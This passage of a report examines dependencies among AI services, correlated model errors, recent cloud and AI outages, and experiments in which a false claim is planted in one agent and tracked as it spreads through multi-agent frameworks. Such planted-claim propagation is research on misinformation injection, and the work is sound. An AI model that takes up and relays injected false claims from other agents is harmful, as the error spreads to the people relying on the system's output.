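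There is much less data on the last layer, the dependencies between agents. Cen and colleagues mapped organisations, Hu and colleagues mapped packages, and Sohail mapped servers, so none of them recorded these dependencies.

### Tracing dependencies backward

An operator can find its suppliers by listing what its agent needs, then what each of those things needs, and so on until nothing is left to trace. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, tested how much this method reveals about a whole network. They started from a sample of outcomes, the end products, and traced back to origins, which need nothing else in the network.

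The test covered 1,620 simulated networks with 100 origins each. Finding 90 of the origins took 7.24 percent of the outcomes on average, but getting a stable ranking of the links took 87.7 percent. The ranking scored each link by the number of origin-outcome pairs it connects.

A small example explains the gap. If ten agents use the same provider, tracing back from any one of them is enough to find the provider, but somebody has to trace all ten to learn that it has ten customers.

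A partial map can also look more reliable than it is. Niu and colleagues studied a network of academic citations by tracing back from 25 of its 50 outcomes. Their ranking of the links they found had a median correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking. When they included the links they had missed, the correlation fell to 0.29.

They also studied Bioconductor, a collection of software for biologists, using 2,030 packages and 9,496 dependencies. They treated 1,416 of the packages as outcomes. One package, rtracklayer, depends on another called GenomicAlignments. If that link broke, 342 of the 1,416 outcome packages, or 24 percent, would fail. This figure is calculated, not observed, and it assumes that nobody repairs or replaces anything.

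Of the 283 end packages the researchers sampled, 67 were among those 342, which is also 24 percent. For this link, tracing a fifth of the outcomes gave almost exactly the right answer.

Picking out the most damaging links is easier than ranking all of them. Niu and colleagues used the same sample to estimate which 5 percent of the Bioconductor links it had uncovered were most damaging. Breaking one of these links did, on average, 99.6 percent as much damage to the unsampled packages as breaking one of the 5 percent that were actually worst. In simulated networks that grew in stages, the figure was only 72 percent. An operator who wants only a short list of critical links may therefore need to trace much less than one would expect from the 87.7 percent figure, provided the sample represents the network well.

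### How substitutes change which links matter

The Bioconductor calculation assumes strict dependency, meaning that a package fails if any input is missing. The ranking of links can be very different under tolerant dependency, where a package can still work with some inputs missing.

Suppose six agents reach their models through a router connected to two providers, A and B. Both providers run in the same data centre, which has a single power line. Three other agents use a tool server that stores its data in a separate cloud.

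| Link that breaks | Agents that stop if the router needs both providers | Agents that stop if the router can use either |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A to the router | 6 | 0 |
| Provider B to the router | 6 | 0 |
| Cloud to the tool server | 3 | 3 |
| Power line to the data centre | 6 | 6 |

The router's links to its providers matter more than the tool server's link to its cloud if the router needs both providers, and less if it can use either. The power line matters in both cases because every route to the six agents passes through the data centre. Niu and colleagues prove more generally that when each node needs only one remaining input to keep working, breaking a link stops exactly those outcomes that can't be reached from an origin without that link.

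Substitutes can greatly reduce the damage. When nodes in the simulated networks failed only after losing at least half of their inputs, a broken link typically did 6 to 9 percent as much damage as under the strict rule.

A small change in the rule can also have a large effect. Niu and colleagues applied the rule to a map of the Rio Grande and its tributaries. The damage was 97 percent of the strict value when losing exactly half of its inputs was enough to make a node fail, but less than 0.1 percent when a node had to lose slightly more than half. Where two streams meet, losing one means losing exactly half of the inputs, which counts as a failure only under the first rule.

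The best way to find critical links can also change when substitutes are available. Under the strict rule, a link's importance depends on how many outcomes lie downstream of it. On the river map, when one remaining input was enough, links chosen by this count did only 10 percent as much damage as the worst links, while links chosen by betweenness, a standard centrality score, did 74 percent as much.

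The rule counts inputs regardless of what they provide, which is an important limitation for AI systems. An agent might work with any of three models but need one particular customer database. Losing the database removes only one input in four, so a rule that requires half the inputs to fail would wrongly count the agent as still working. A realistic map would show that the models can replace one another but not the database.

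### Different models can make the same mistakes

A second provider is useful when the first is down, but less so when the first gives a wrong answer, because the second may give the same one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

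On the second set, sharing an architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7. Both are small compared with the 30-point gap between average agreement and chance, so linking models only by architecture and developer would miss most of their similarity. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

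Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. If one wrong option is especially plausible, many models will choose it even if they have little else in common. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same right answer and all be marked wrong, which could make them look more alike than they are.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants were probably a poor fit, so shared errors can't explain the whole difference.

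Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the study cites as typical for human forecasters.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs by different models often failed the same tests. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

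Copies of the same model can have even less to add. Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their forecasts then reduces random error as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be worth only about 1.5. In the study's simulated market, ten copies did no better than one.

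Copies of a model can all fail from the same cause even if no failure spreads between them, just as neighbouring streets can all flood in the same rainstorm even if no water runs from one to another. The copies may have different instructions or documents, so one may fail while another doesn't.

Adding the shared model to the map as a node would show that its copies have a common cause of failure, but not which inputs make them fail or how often another company's model would fail on the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should measure how similarly models behave and check the results against actual failures.

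### What the public maps leave out

Cen and colleagues' map is incomplete because companies don't publish most of their contracts. About 80 percent of the relationships on it were each found in only one document, so many others could easily have gone unreported. The relationships it does include seem fairly accurate. Of 50 that the researchers checked at random, 45 were fully correct, one had a wrong detail, and the sources for the other four were no longer accessible.

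The search method also affects the rankings. All 15 organisations with the most links were among the 36 developers that the search started from. They may well be the most important, but starting from them also made them the most likely to rank highly. TSMC wasn't on the starting list, and a search that began with chip manufacturers might have found many more links to it. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their map is most complete around large model developers. Niu and colleagues' encouraging result for the worst Bioconductor links may not carry over to the AI map, because the map doesn't start from a representative sample of end users.

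Tool servers are hard to study because access to them is often restricted. Sohail could not include companies' private servers, and 63 of the 76 public servers that responded required a login to see their tools. Even a complete list of servers would not show which agents rely on them.

Outsiders also rarely know which data centres a provider uses, how much spare capacity it has or whether its customers have tested their backups. A supplier looks less critical than it is when some of its customers are unreported, and more critical when their backups are unreported. If two providers rent the same data centre and neither says so, it may be missing from a map of dependencies even though losing it would stop both.

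An operator can find out much of this for its own agents by asking its suppliers, and that may be enough to decide which service to restore or replace first. But it can't see how many other companies would switch to the same backup at the same time. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) similarly argues that British companies that build on the same few models can't individually see this shared dependency. According to the paper, the British government will probably bring major AI and cloud providers under a set of rules for suppliers that many financial firms rely on. Regulators could then ask the providers directly.

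## Outages of AI and cloud services, and how they were repaired

When several services stop together and one repair brings them all back, they probably all depended on the repaired part. Outage records can therefore reveal dependencies that public maps leave out. For AI services, these records are the closest equivalent to the traffic and power-cut data that researchers collected after hurricanes.

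### Three AI services fail in one morning

On the morning of 3 September 2026, many people had trouble using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The times below come mostly from WIRED. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) add some of the companies' statements.

| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Cause the company gave |
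|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 | Routing fixed at 8:17, incident closed by 9:55 | A routing error |

All three had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup would have had problems with both for two and three-quarter hours.

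CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but gives a start time for Claude seven minutes earlier. The gap is too small to settle the order, because a company may post a notice some time after the trouble starts. For example, OpenAI's routing error began at 7:43, but OpenAI posted its incident notice at 7:58, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

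### Did the services share a supplier?

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic was probably one of them, because it rents computing power from the company. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent for one data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, at $1.25 billion a month. A fault in Memphis could therefore have stopped Grok and reduced the capacity available to Anthropic's Claude.

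The layout of the sites complicates this explanation. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, states that SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic and kept newer sites, more than ten miles away, for its own AI. If Grok runs at the newer sites, a fault inside one building would not have stopped both services. The fault would have to be in something the sites share, such as a power supply or a network connection.

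Anthropic could settle the matter by saying whether it lost capacity in Memphis that morning. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said it did, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned an outside cause to WIRED.

A shared supplier is a weaker explanation for ChatGPT's failure, because OpenAI blamed its own routing and none of these reports mentions OpenAI using the Memphis site. CircleID adds that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents at the time. The Debrief's *Cloudflare reports spike in unusual traffic as outage limits access to ChatGPT* (2025) describes how many users lost access to ChatGPT, X and Spotify when Cloudflare did fail in November 2025, and how Cloudflare acknowledged the problem the same day.

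### Did users overload one service after another?

Grok went down more than an hour before ChatGPT did, so the outages don't fit a chain reaction in which Claude's users moved to ChatGPT, overloaded it and then moved on to Grok. Such a chain reaction would resemble the overload model of Motter and Lai, in which a failed node's work shifts to other nodes and brings them down.

A shorter chain, in which users of both Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, fits the times better but probably doesn't explain the main problem. OpenAI had fixed its routing by 8:17, while Claude and Grok were still failing. If displaced users had been the main cause, ChatGPT should have stayed overloaded after the fix. Xinhua mentions a later period of errors at OpenAI, and extra users may have contributed to that.

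Automatic switching is a less likely cause. A program that loses access to Claude would normally switch to OpenAI's API, the interface other software uses to access OpenAI's models. But the company named ChatGPT and Codex in its statements that morning, not the API.

Claude's users saw "overloaded" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A rush of users could cause these errors, but so could a loss of machines while demand stayed the same, for example if part of a rented data centre failed.

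Traffic counts would help distinguish between the explanations. A sharp rise in the number of people opening ChatGPT before 7:43 would support the switching explanation. If that number stayed flat while errors rose, the cause was probably internal. The counts would need to track people, not just requests, because a program that gets no answer may send the same request many times.

None of the companies' statements in the press included such counts. OpenAI later published a write-up of its incident that morning, so that incident may be better documented than the others.

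### Could it have been chance?

Suppose that each of the three services has one serious outage a month, lasting three hours and starting at a random time. Together they have 36 outages a year. A month has about 730 hours, so after one service fails, each of the others has a 3/730 chance of failing within the next three hours. All three should therefore overlap about

36 × (3/730)² = 0.0006

times a year, or once in about 1,600 years.

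That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Outages may be more frequent and may cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. Claude and Grok may also have failed together because of Memphis, in which case only ChatGPT's outage would have to be a coincidence. The table gives the average time between overlaps under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Outages start at any hour | Outages start only during a 40-hour working week |
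|---|---|---|
| Three separate causes, each monthly | 1,600 years | 90 years |
| Three separate causes, each weekly | 20 years | 14 months |
| One cause for Claude and Grok and another for ChatGPT, each monthly | 10 years | 2.4 years |
| One cause for Claude and Grok and another for ChatGPT, each weekly | 6 months | 7 weeks |

Published reliability figures are closer to the monthly rows. Notebookcheck reports 99.64 percent uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and 99.4 percent for Claude's website. That works out to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime, equivalent to roughly three or four three-hour outages each.

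Smaller incidents are far more common. IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* counts 24 at Anthropic, totalling about 89 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totalling about 45 hours. If they had started at random times, the two companies' incidents would have overlapped for about five hours that month. Two overlapping entries on status pages are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause, much weaker than three serious outages at once.

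The most plausible account is probably that a problem in Memphis stopped Grok and may have reduced Claude's capacity, and that OpenAI had a separate fault an hour later. This explanation requires only one coincidence and fits what all three companies said, but it remains a guess until Anthropic or SpaceXAI says more.

### Overload and repair within one provider

There is better evidence of overload within a single provider. On 14 July 2026, a configuration change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. That part became overloaded, which could have happened without a rise in total traffic. Service returned about 40 minutes later, after OpenAI reversed the change.

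In another incident, OpenAI found that services relying on an overloaded database had made the overload worse by repeatedly retrying their requests. After engineers restored the core services, the services that depended on them needed more time to rebuild their capacity.

A new failure may also follow a repair. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure supplier's maintenance system changed more network equipment than intended and cut off traffic to one region. OpenAI began moving traffic elsewhere about an hour later, and the supplier reversed the change in the late morning.

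The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then activated in other regions and discarded OpenAI's traffic. Service took about three more hours to recover fully. OpenAI doesn't explain what set off the protection, but the sudden return or rerouting of so much traffic may have looked like an attack.

Many of these failures leave a service partly working. According to OpenAI, an incident on 2 June 2026 slowed its API, made Codex reject valid requests and stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT. A model in which each node is either working or failed would leave out most of this detail.

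### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a major failure in its northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The failure disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure and the repairs in enough detail to follow them step by step.

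The failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs look up the database's name in a directory to get the addresses of machines that can handle their requests. Three copies of a program update the directory, each in a separate group of data centres, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

That night, one copy was running very late with an old list of addresses. Another copy installed a newer list and began deleting outdated ones. Before it finished deleting them, the slow copy replaced the new list with its old one. The other copy then deleted that list because it was out of date, which left the directory entry empty and the system in a state that none of the copies could repair.

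The backup copies were meant to prevent failures, but this fault could occur only because there was more than one of them. In a network model, adding a spare usually makes a node harder to bring down. To represent this fault, the model would need to include how the spares interact.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The directory entry becomes empty, and programs can't connect to the database. |
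| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers find the cause. |
| 1:15 a.m. | A temporary fix reconnects some internal services and repairs tools that the engineers need. |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the directory entry. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tries to catch up and gets stuck. |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit the work reaching that system and start restarting some of its machines. |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system has caught up, but a backlog of network settings has built up elsewhere. |
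| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic safety feature that is taking healthy machines out of service. |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual servers get their network settings at normal speed again. |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers finish removing the limits on starting virtual servers. |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends. |

Engineers fixed the first fault in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours. Most of the delay came from work that had piled up while the database was unavailable.

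AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management system must check each physical machine every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and can start new virtual servers only on machines it has a lease on. The checks need the database, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running kept working.

When the database returned, the management system tried to renew all the missing leases at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt went back in the queue, so the system stayed busy without making progress.

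As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the system can complete 100 renewals a minute, divides its effort equally among all the requests it has, and abandons any request after 10 minutes. With 500 requests, each takes 5 minutes and succeeds. With 5,000, each would take 50 minutes, so they all time out and start again. If engineers admit only 800 at a time, each full batch takes 8 minutes, and all 5,000 are done in 50 minutes.

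AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some machines to clear their queues. All the leases were back about 75 minutes later.

The next backlog was in the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Customers could start servers again, but many of the new servers couldn't yet communicate. A separate system that tests servers detected some of these failures and took machines out of service, then put them back when they passed the next test. This switching overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic feature that removed still more capacity, including healthy machines. Connection errors ended after engineers turned that feature off.

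### Was the database a recovery multiplier?

Repairing the database helped many services at once. Customers could again query data in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, at 2:21 a.m., and most functions of AWS's call-centre service also returned. The database was a very good place to start, judged by Liu and Mostafavi's idea of a recovery multiplier.

The database was also a hub, and this best-connected node was the right one to repair first. Many services could not work without it, so repairing them first would have achieved little. This differs from the Houston threshold model, where an area can recover with help from any large enough share of its neighbours.

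An even earlier repair had a large effect for its size. The temporary fix at 1:15 a.m. restored the engineers' tools, and the service that issues temporary security credentials recovered four minutes later. Before the fix, the failure had slowed repairs by disrupting those tools, much as flooded roads kept crews from reaching broken power lines in Danziger and Barabási's study.

The later repairs are harder to represent as choices of a node, because they did not involve choosing which failed service to restore first. At 4:14 a.m. engineers needed to slow the incoming work, and at 9:36 they needed to turn off a safety feature. A map of AWS's services might have led them to the database, but not to either of these steps.

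The usefulness of each repair also depended on which repairs engineers had already made. Clearing the management system's queue at midnight would have done nothing, because the system's checks still needed the database. After the database returned, clearing that queue allowed customers to start servers again. A single score for each node can't capture this dependence.

A more serious problem for threshold models is that demand returns during recovery. In the Houston model, one area's recovery can only help its neighbours. But in the AWS failure, the physical machines competed for the same management system, so trying to recover them all at once prevented a quick recovery. A model of cloud repair needs to include limited capacity and queued work as well as dependencies.

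AWS engineers responded by delaying background jobs in Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on request, so that requests needing an immediate answer could go first. Lambda had enough capacity again by 11:27 a.m., but AWS took until 2:15 p.m. to clear the backlog.

Some Redshift customers waited much longer because automatic repairs required replacement servers that AWS could not start. The backlog began to clear at 2:46 p.m., and the last affected groups of servers returned at 4:05 the next morning, nearly 26 hours after the database recovered.

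The failure also crossed regions. Some Redshift customers around the world couldn't log in for about 90 minutes because a software defect made every region use a login service in northern Virginia, a dependency that could easily have been missing from a regional map.

A system that returns wrong answers can do more harm than one that doesn't respond. AWS's customer-support site moved to another region as planned, but it then locked out legitimate users for nearly three hours. The site was designed to ignore the system that checks customer accounts if that system didn't respond. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the site accepted them.

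This account is good evidence of how failures and repairs interacted, because AWS could see its own systems. If engineers had limited the work before restoring the database at 2:25 a.m., the first backlog might not have gotten stuck, but the account isn't enough to establish that. AWS has since planned to test the management system's recovery process, which should give better evidence than a single failure.

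### Common causes with separate repairs

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction. Staff often had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

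The update was a common cause, and most of the affected computers did not depend on one another. Repairing one did not help repair another, so there was usually no recovery multiplier. A computer that stored the keys needed to unlock other computers' disks would be an exception. A hospital still had good reasons to repair some machines first because of what they did for patients.

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a few days. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the known causes. Microsoft blamed two bugs for an email failure that lasted nearly a day and affected 450 million users. One had gone unnoticed for three months, and the other had appeared the day before. At the Federal Aviation Administration, a router problem in Arkansas led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations.

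Several United Airlines applications for pilots went down for 30 minutes, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for a reason officials did not specify. American authorities ruled out cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said they believed the cause was companies patching software flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of these flaws, which leaves less time to test each fix.

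Clayton's explanation is plausible, but the reported causes don't establish it. A router problem may be unrelated to patches, and a bug can enter software through any kind of change. To test the explanation, investigators would need to check whether a recent security fix introduced each fault, and whether outages have become more common at organisations that patch more often.

If Clayton is right, the airline and the email service failed in the same week because both were under pressure to change their software quickly. That common cause would not appear on any map of dependencies, and the two failures would still have needed separate repairs.

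Claude also had problems later that month. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors across nearly all Claude models. Anthropic announced within eight minutes that it had found the cause, but did not name it in its updates. This is enough information to count and time the outage, but not to classify it as contagion, overload or common cause.

### What outage records leave out

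Companies publish detailed accounts mostly of their largest failures. AWS promises a public summary only when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact". Google's health page showed no Gemini incident on 3 September, but Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* notes that outside monitoring found a brief rise in failures in the Gemini API. IsDown counted no official incidents for Gemini or xAI in January, which may partly reflect how much each company chose to report.

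User reports have a different problem, because their number depends on how many people use a service. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes data from Downdetector, a website where people report outages. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that rise reflects real disruption, but Claude also gained many users. ChatGPT's typical daily reports fell by nearly half between April 2025 and April 2026 even though its use grew, which is better evidence that it became more reliable.

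Incident databases can add their own errors. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, dates the September outages to June 2024 and suggests Microsoft Azure as a possible cause. A second entry, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), lists Gemini among the failed services and states that the companies confirmed the disruptions. Anyone who fitted a model to both entries would count the same morning's outages as two events two years apart.

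Successful backups are almost entirely missing from public outage reports. If a company's agent loses its model and switches to another within seconds, customers may notice nothing, and the company has no reason to announce it. Suppose 1,000 faults occur in a year and backups contain 990 of them. Someone who saw only the other ten would conclude that every fault spreads.

The same gap affects estimates of recovery. To learn how many suppliers a service can lose and still work, researchers need records of the times it lost suppliers and kept working. They also need to know how much traffic moved to the backup, since many companies may switch to the same one at once. Operators could collect both by logging every switch to a backup, including those that caused no trouble.

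## Experiments on errors spreading between AI agents

Outage records cover services that stop working, but a false claim can spread between agents that all keep running. To study this, researchers plant a claim in one agent and track which others adopt it. They can then repeat the experiment with the same agents linked differently, which is not possible with a real disaster.

### One false claim in six frameworks

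In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through groups of agents built with six frameworks, which are software packages for making agents work together. Each group had three or four agents, with roles such as manager, engineer and reviewer. The researchers put the claim, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

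In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent did. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped groups, where workers communicate through a manager, it spread to all the workers once the manager had adopted it. In groups that shared one conversation, it reached every agent within three steps. Several groups included a reviewer or quality checker, but these agents did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

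These results show that a whole group can come to accept a false claim, but not how often this happens with an ordinary mistake. Agents tend to treat their standing instructions as true, and the other agents probably had no way to check whether the data had moved. In separate runs, Xie and colleagues put false claims into ordinary messages and checked whether they appeared in the group's final product. Bluntly stated claims seldom did, although they appeared in 47 percent of runs on one set of tasks in the MetaGPT framework.

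More persuasive claims usually reached the final product, except in CrewAI, where they got through in 32 to 52 percent of runs. LangGraph has the same star shape, but they got through in 98 to 100 percent of its runs, so a map of the links would not have predicted the difference.

### Starting from the hub

In both star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started with the manager reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the average infection rate was 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI.

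Those two figures are surprisingly low. One agent in a group of four is 25 percent of the group, so if the figures are average shares, then in many runs even the worker that received the claim did not repeat it. One possible reason is that LangGraph's manager decides which worker acts next and may never have called on that worker. A false claim is clearly dangerous when it starts with the manager, but the manager's messages are also instructions that workers are supposed to follow, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the manager's position from the effect of its authority.

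In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied network position alone by simulating groups of 10,000 agents that all had the same role. Pairs of linked agents repeatedly chose between two words, trying to match each other. The simulation drew each choice from probabilities that some of the same researchers had measured earlier on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, rather than querying a live model each time.

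After a group of agents had settled on one word, Passaro and colleagues replaced some of them with agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of replacements that changed the whole group's choice at least half the time. On a network with large hubs, the median share was 3 percent when they replaced the best-connected agents, 16 percent when they replaced random agents, and 35 percent when they replaced the agents with the fewest links.

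The three figures are nearly the same if we count links instead of agents. The best-connected 3 percent of agents had about 55 links each, while the average agent had fewer than 9, so they held about 16 percent of all link ends. A random 16 percent of agents held about the same share, as did the least-connected 35 percent. On a second network with much smaller hubs, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 percent, in the same order, and by a similar estimate each group held about 13 percent of the link ends.

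The simulation chose a random link for each conversation, so an agent with ten times as many links took part in ten times as many conversations. The hubs' influence seems to have come from how much they talked, so a hub that talked no more often than other agents might have much less influence. The result also concerns a convention, where neither word is wrong. Agents may be harder to persuade when they can check a claim against evidence.

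### Testing the epidemic model

Xie and colleagues also fitted an epidemic model to the spread of a claim. The model's transmission and recovery rates are probabilities per round, and an agent recovers by dropping the claim.

To test the model, they linked five agents in four ways and ran each arrangement 20 times, with five rounds per run. They planted a random, meaningless codeword instead of a false claim, and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. The table gives the fitted rates and the spectral radius of each set of links.

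| Links between the five agents | Transmission rate | Recovery rate | Spectral radius | Final share with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | At least 1 if there is a return link | 82% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed ones. But each curve had only four points, and the model has two adjustable numbers. The fit also assumed that all five agents were equally likely to have the codeword at the start, although the researchers had planted it at one position. A good match to the total is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts which agent gets the codeword next.

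The transmission rate is a more serious problem. Xie and colleagues treat it as a property of the agents, separate from the links, so it should be about the same in all four arrangements, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. Suppose one agent in five has the codeword and everyone reads everyone else. The model predicts that 94 percent of the agents will have it one round later if it uses the rate from the chain, but 50 percent if it uses the rate fitted to this arrangement. An operator who measured the rate in a chain would overestimate how quickly an error spreads in a group chat.

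The near-zero recovery rates also make the model's condition for growth too easy to meet. Any network with a loop has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with a recovery rate of 0.025, any transmission rate above 0.025 meets the condition. Almost every group of agents with a loop then counts as dangerous, and the condition can't help an operator choose between them.

The condition also underestimates the spread in the chain. The study's appendix confirms that the chain's links ran only one way, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition predicts that an outbreak can't grow. Yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents. Xie and colleagues do warn that the condition is a rough guide and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

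When they fitted the model to their runs with persuasive false claims and real tasks, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. The transmission rate also differed between frameworks of the same shape. For the two stars, it was 0.22 in CrewAI and 0.47 in LangGraph, and for the two chains, it was 0.59 in MetaGPT and 0.99 in LangChain.

### How agents respond to several others

A likely reason for the changing rate is that one message has less effect on an agent that reads many. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured this kind of response directly by telling an agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asking whether it would share the post too. The study repeated each question 200 times, using Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

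An agent that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had. An agent that followed 152 accounts needed 12 to 18. The number needed rose with the number of accounts followed, but less than proportionally. These agents therefore fell between the epidemic model, where the number of contacts that have shared matters, and Watts's threshold model, where the proportion matters. In most cases, the chance of sharing rose gradually, without a sharp threshold.

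When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had, it shared the post 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Hubs are therefore easier to influence than Watts's model suggests.

The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for three other posts. On a sparse network of 1,000 agents, the gun-rights post could spread from 1.6 percent of agents to 73 percent. None of the other posts jumped suddenly like this on that network.

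Baumann and Starnini then put the measured responses into an existing mathematical theory of cascades. In simulations where the language model made every decision, the theory closely predicted the results, including the points at which a post suddenly spread widely. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often wrong. The results are encouraging for network models because the theory worked once it had the right response for each agent. But the test was easy, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Sharing an opinion is also different from accepting a false claim.

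### Enough links for accuracy, few enough to contain errors

An agent that reads other agents' answers can correct its own mistakes, but it can also pick up theirs. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) worked out when a group can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to keep errors from multiplying.

For accuracy, they assume that each agent compares its own answer with its neighbours' and goes with the majority. Suppose each answer is right 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. With two neighbours, the majority is right with probability

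0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72.

More neighbours raise this further, and an agent needs 16 of them to reach 90 percent.

Those same links can carry a false claim. In the model, an agent that repeats the claim exposes each neighbour to it an average of τ times before it stops. Each exposure has a probability q of making the neighbour adopt and repeat the claim. If every agent has k links, one early case therefore causes

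q × τ × k

new cases. This is the reproduction number, and it must stay below 1 to contain the claim. Niu, Shu and Zhao give an example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12.

| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | Reproduction number with 16 links per agent | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

Rearranging the links doesn't help in the last case. When agents have different numbers of links, the spectral radius replaces k. If links run both ways, the spectral radius is the largest possible value of xᵀAx / xᵀx, where A is the table of links and x is any list of numbers, one for each agent. When every number in x is 1, this ratio equals the average number of links per agent, so the spectral radius is at least that average. If every agent needs 16 links, the average is at least 16. Giving every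 agent exactly 16 links achieves this minimum, and hubs with extra links would only make errors harder to contain.

The accuracy requirement depends heavily on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently, and copies of the same model often don't. A group of copies might never reach 90 percent accuracy, no matter how many links it had, but the links would still spread false claims.

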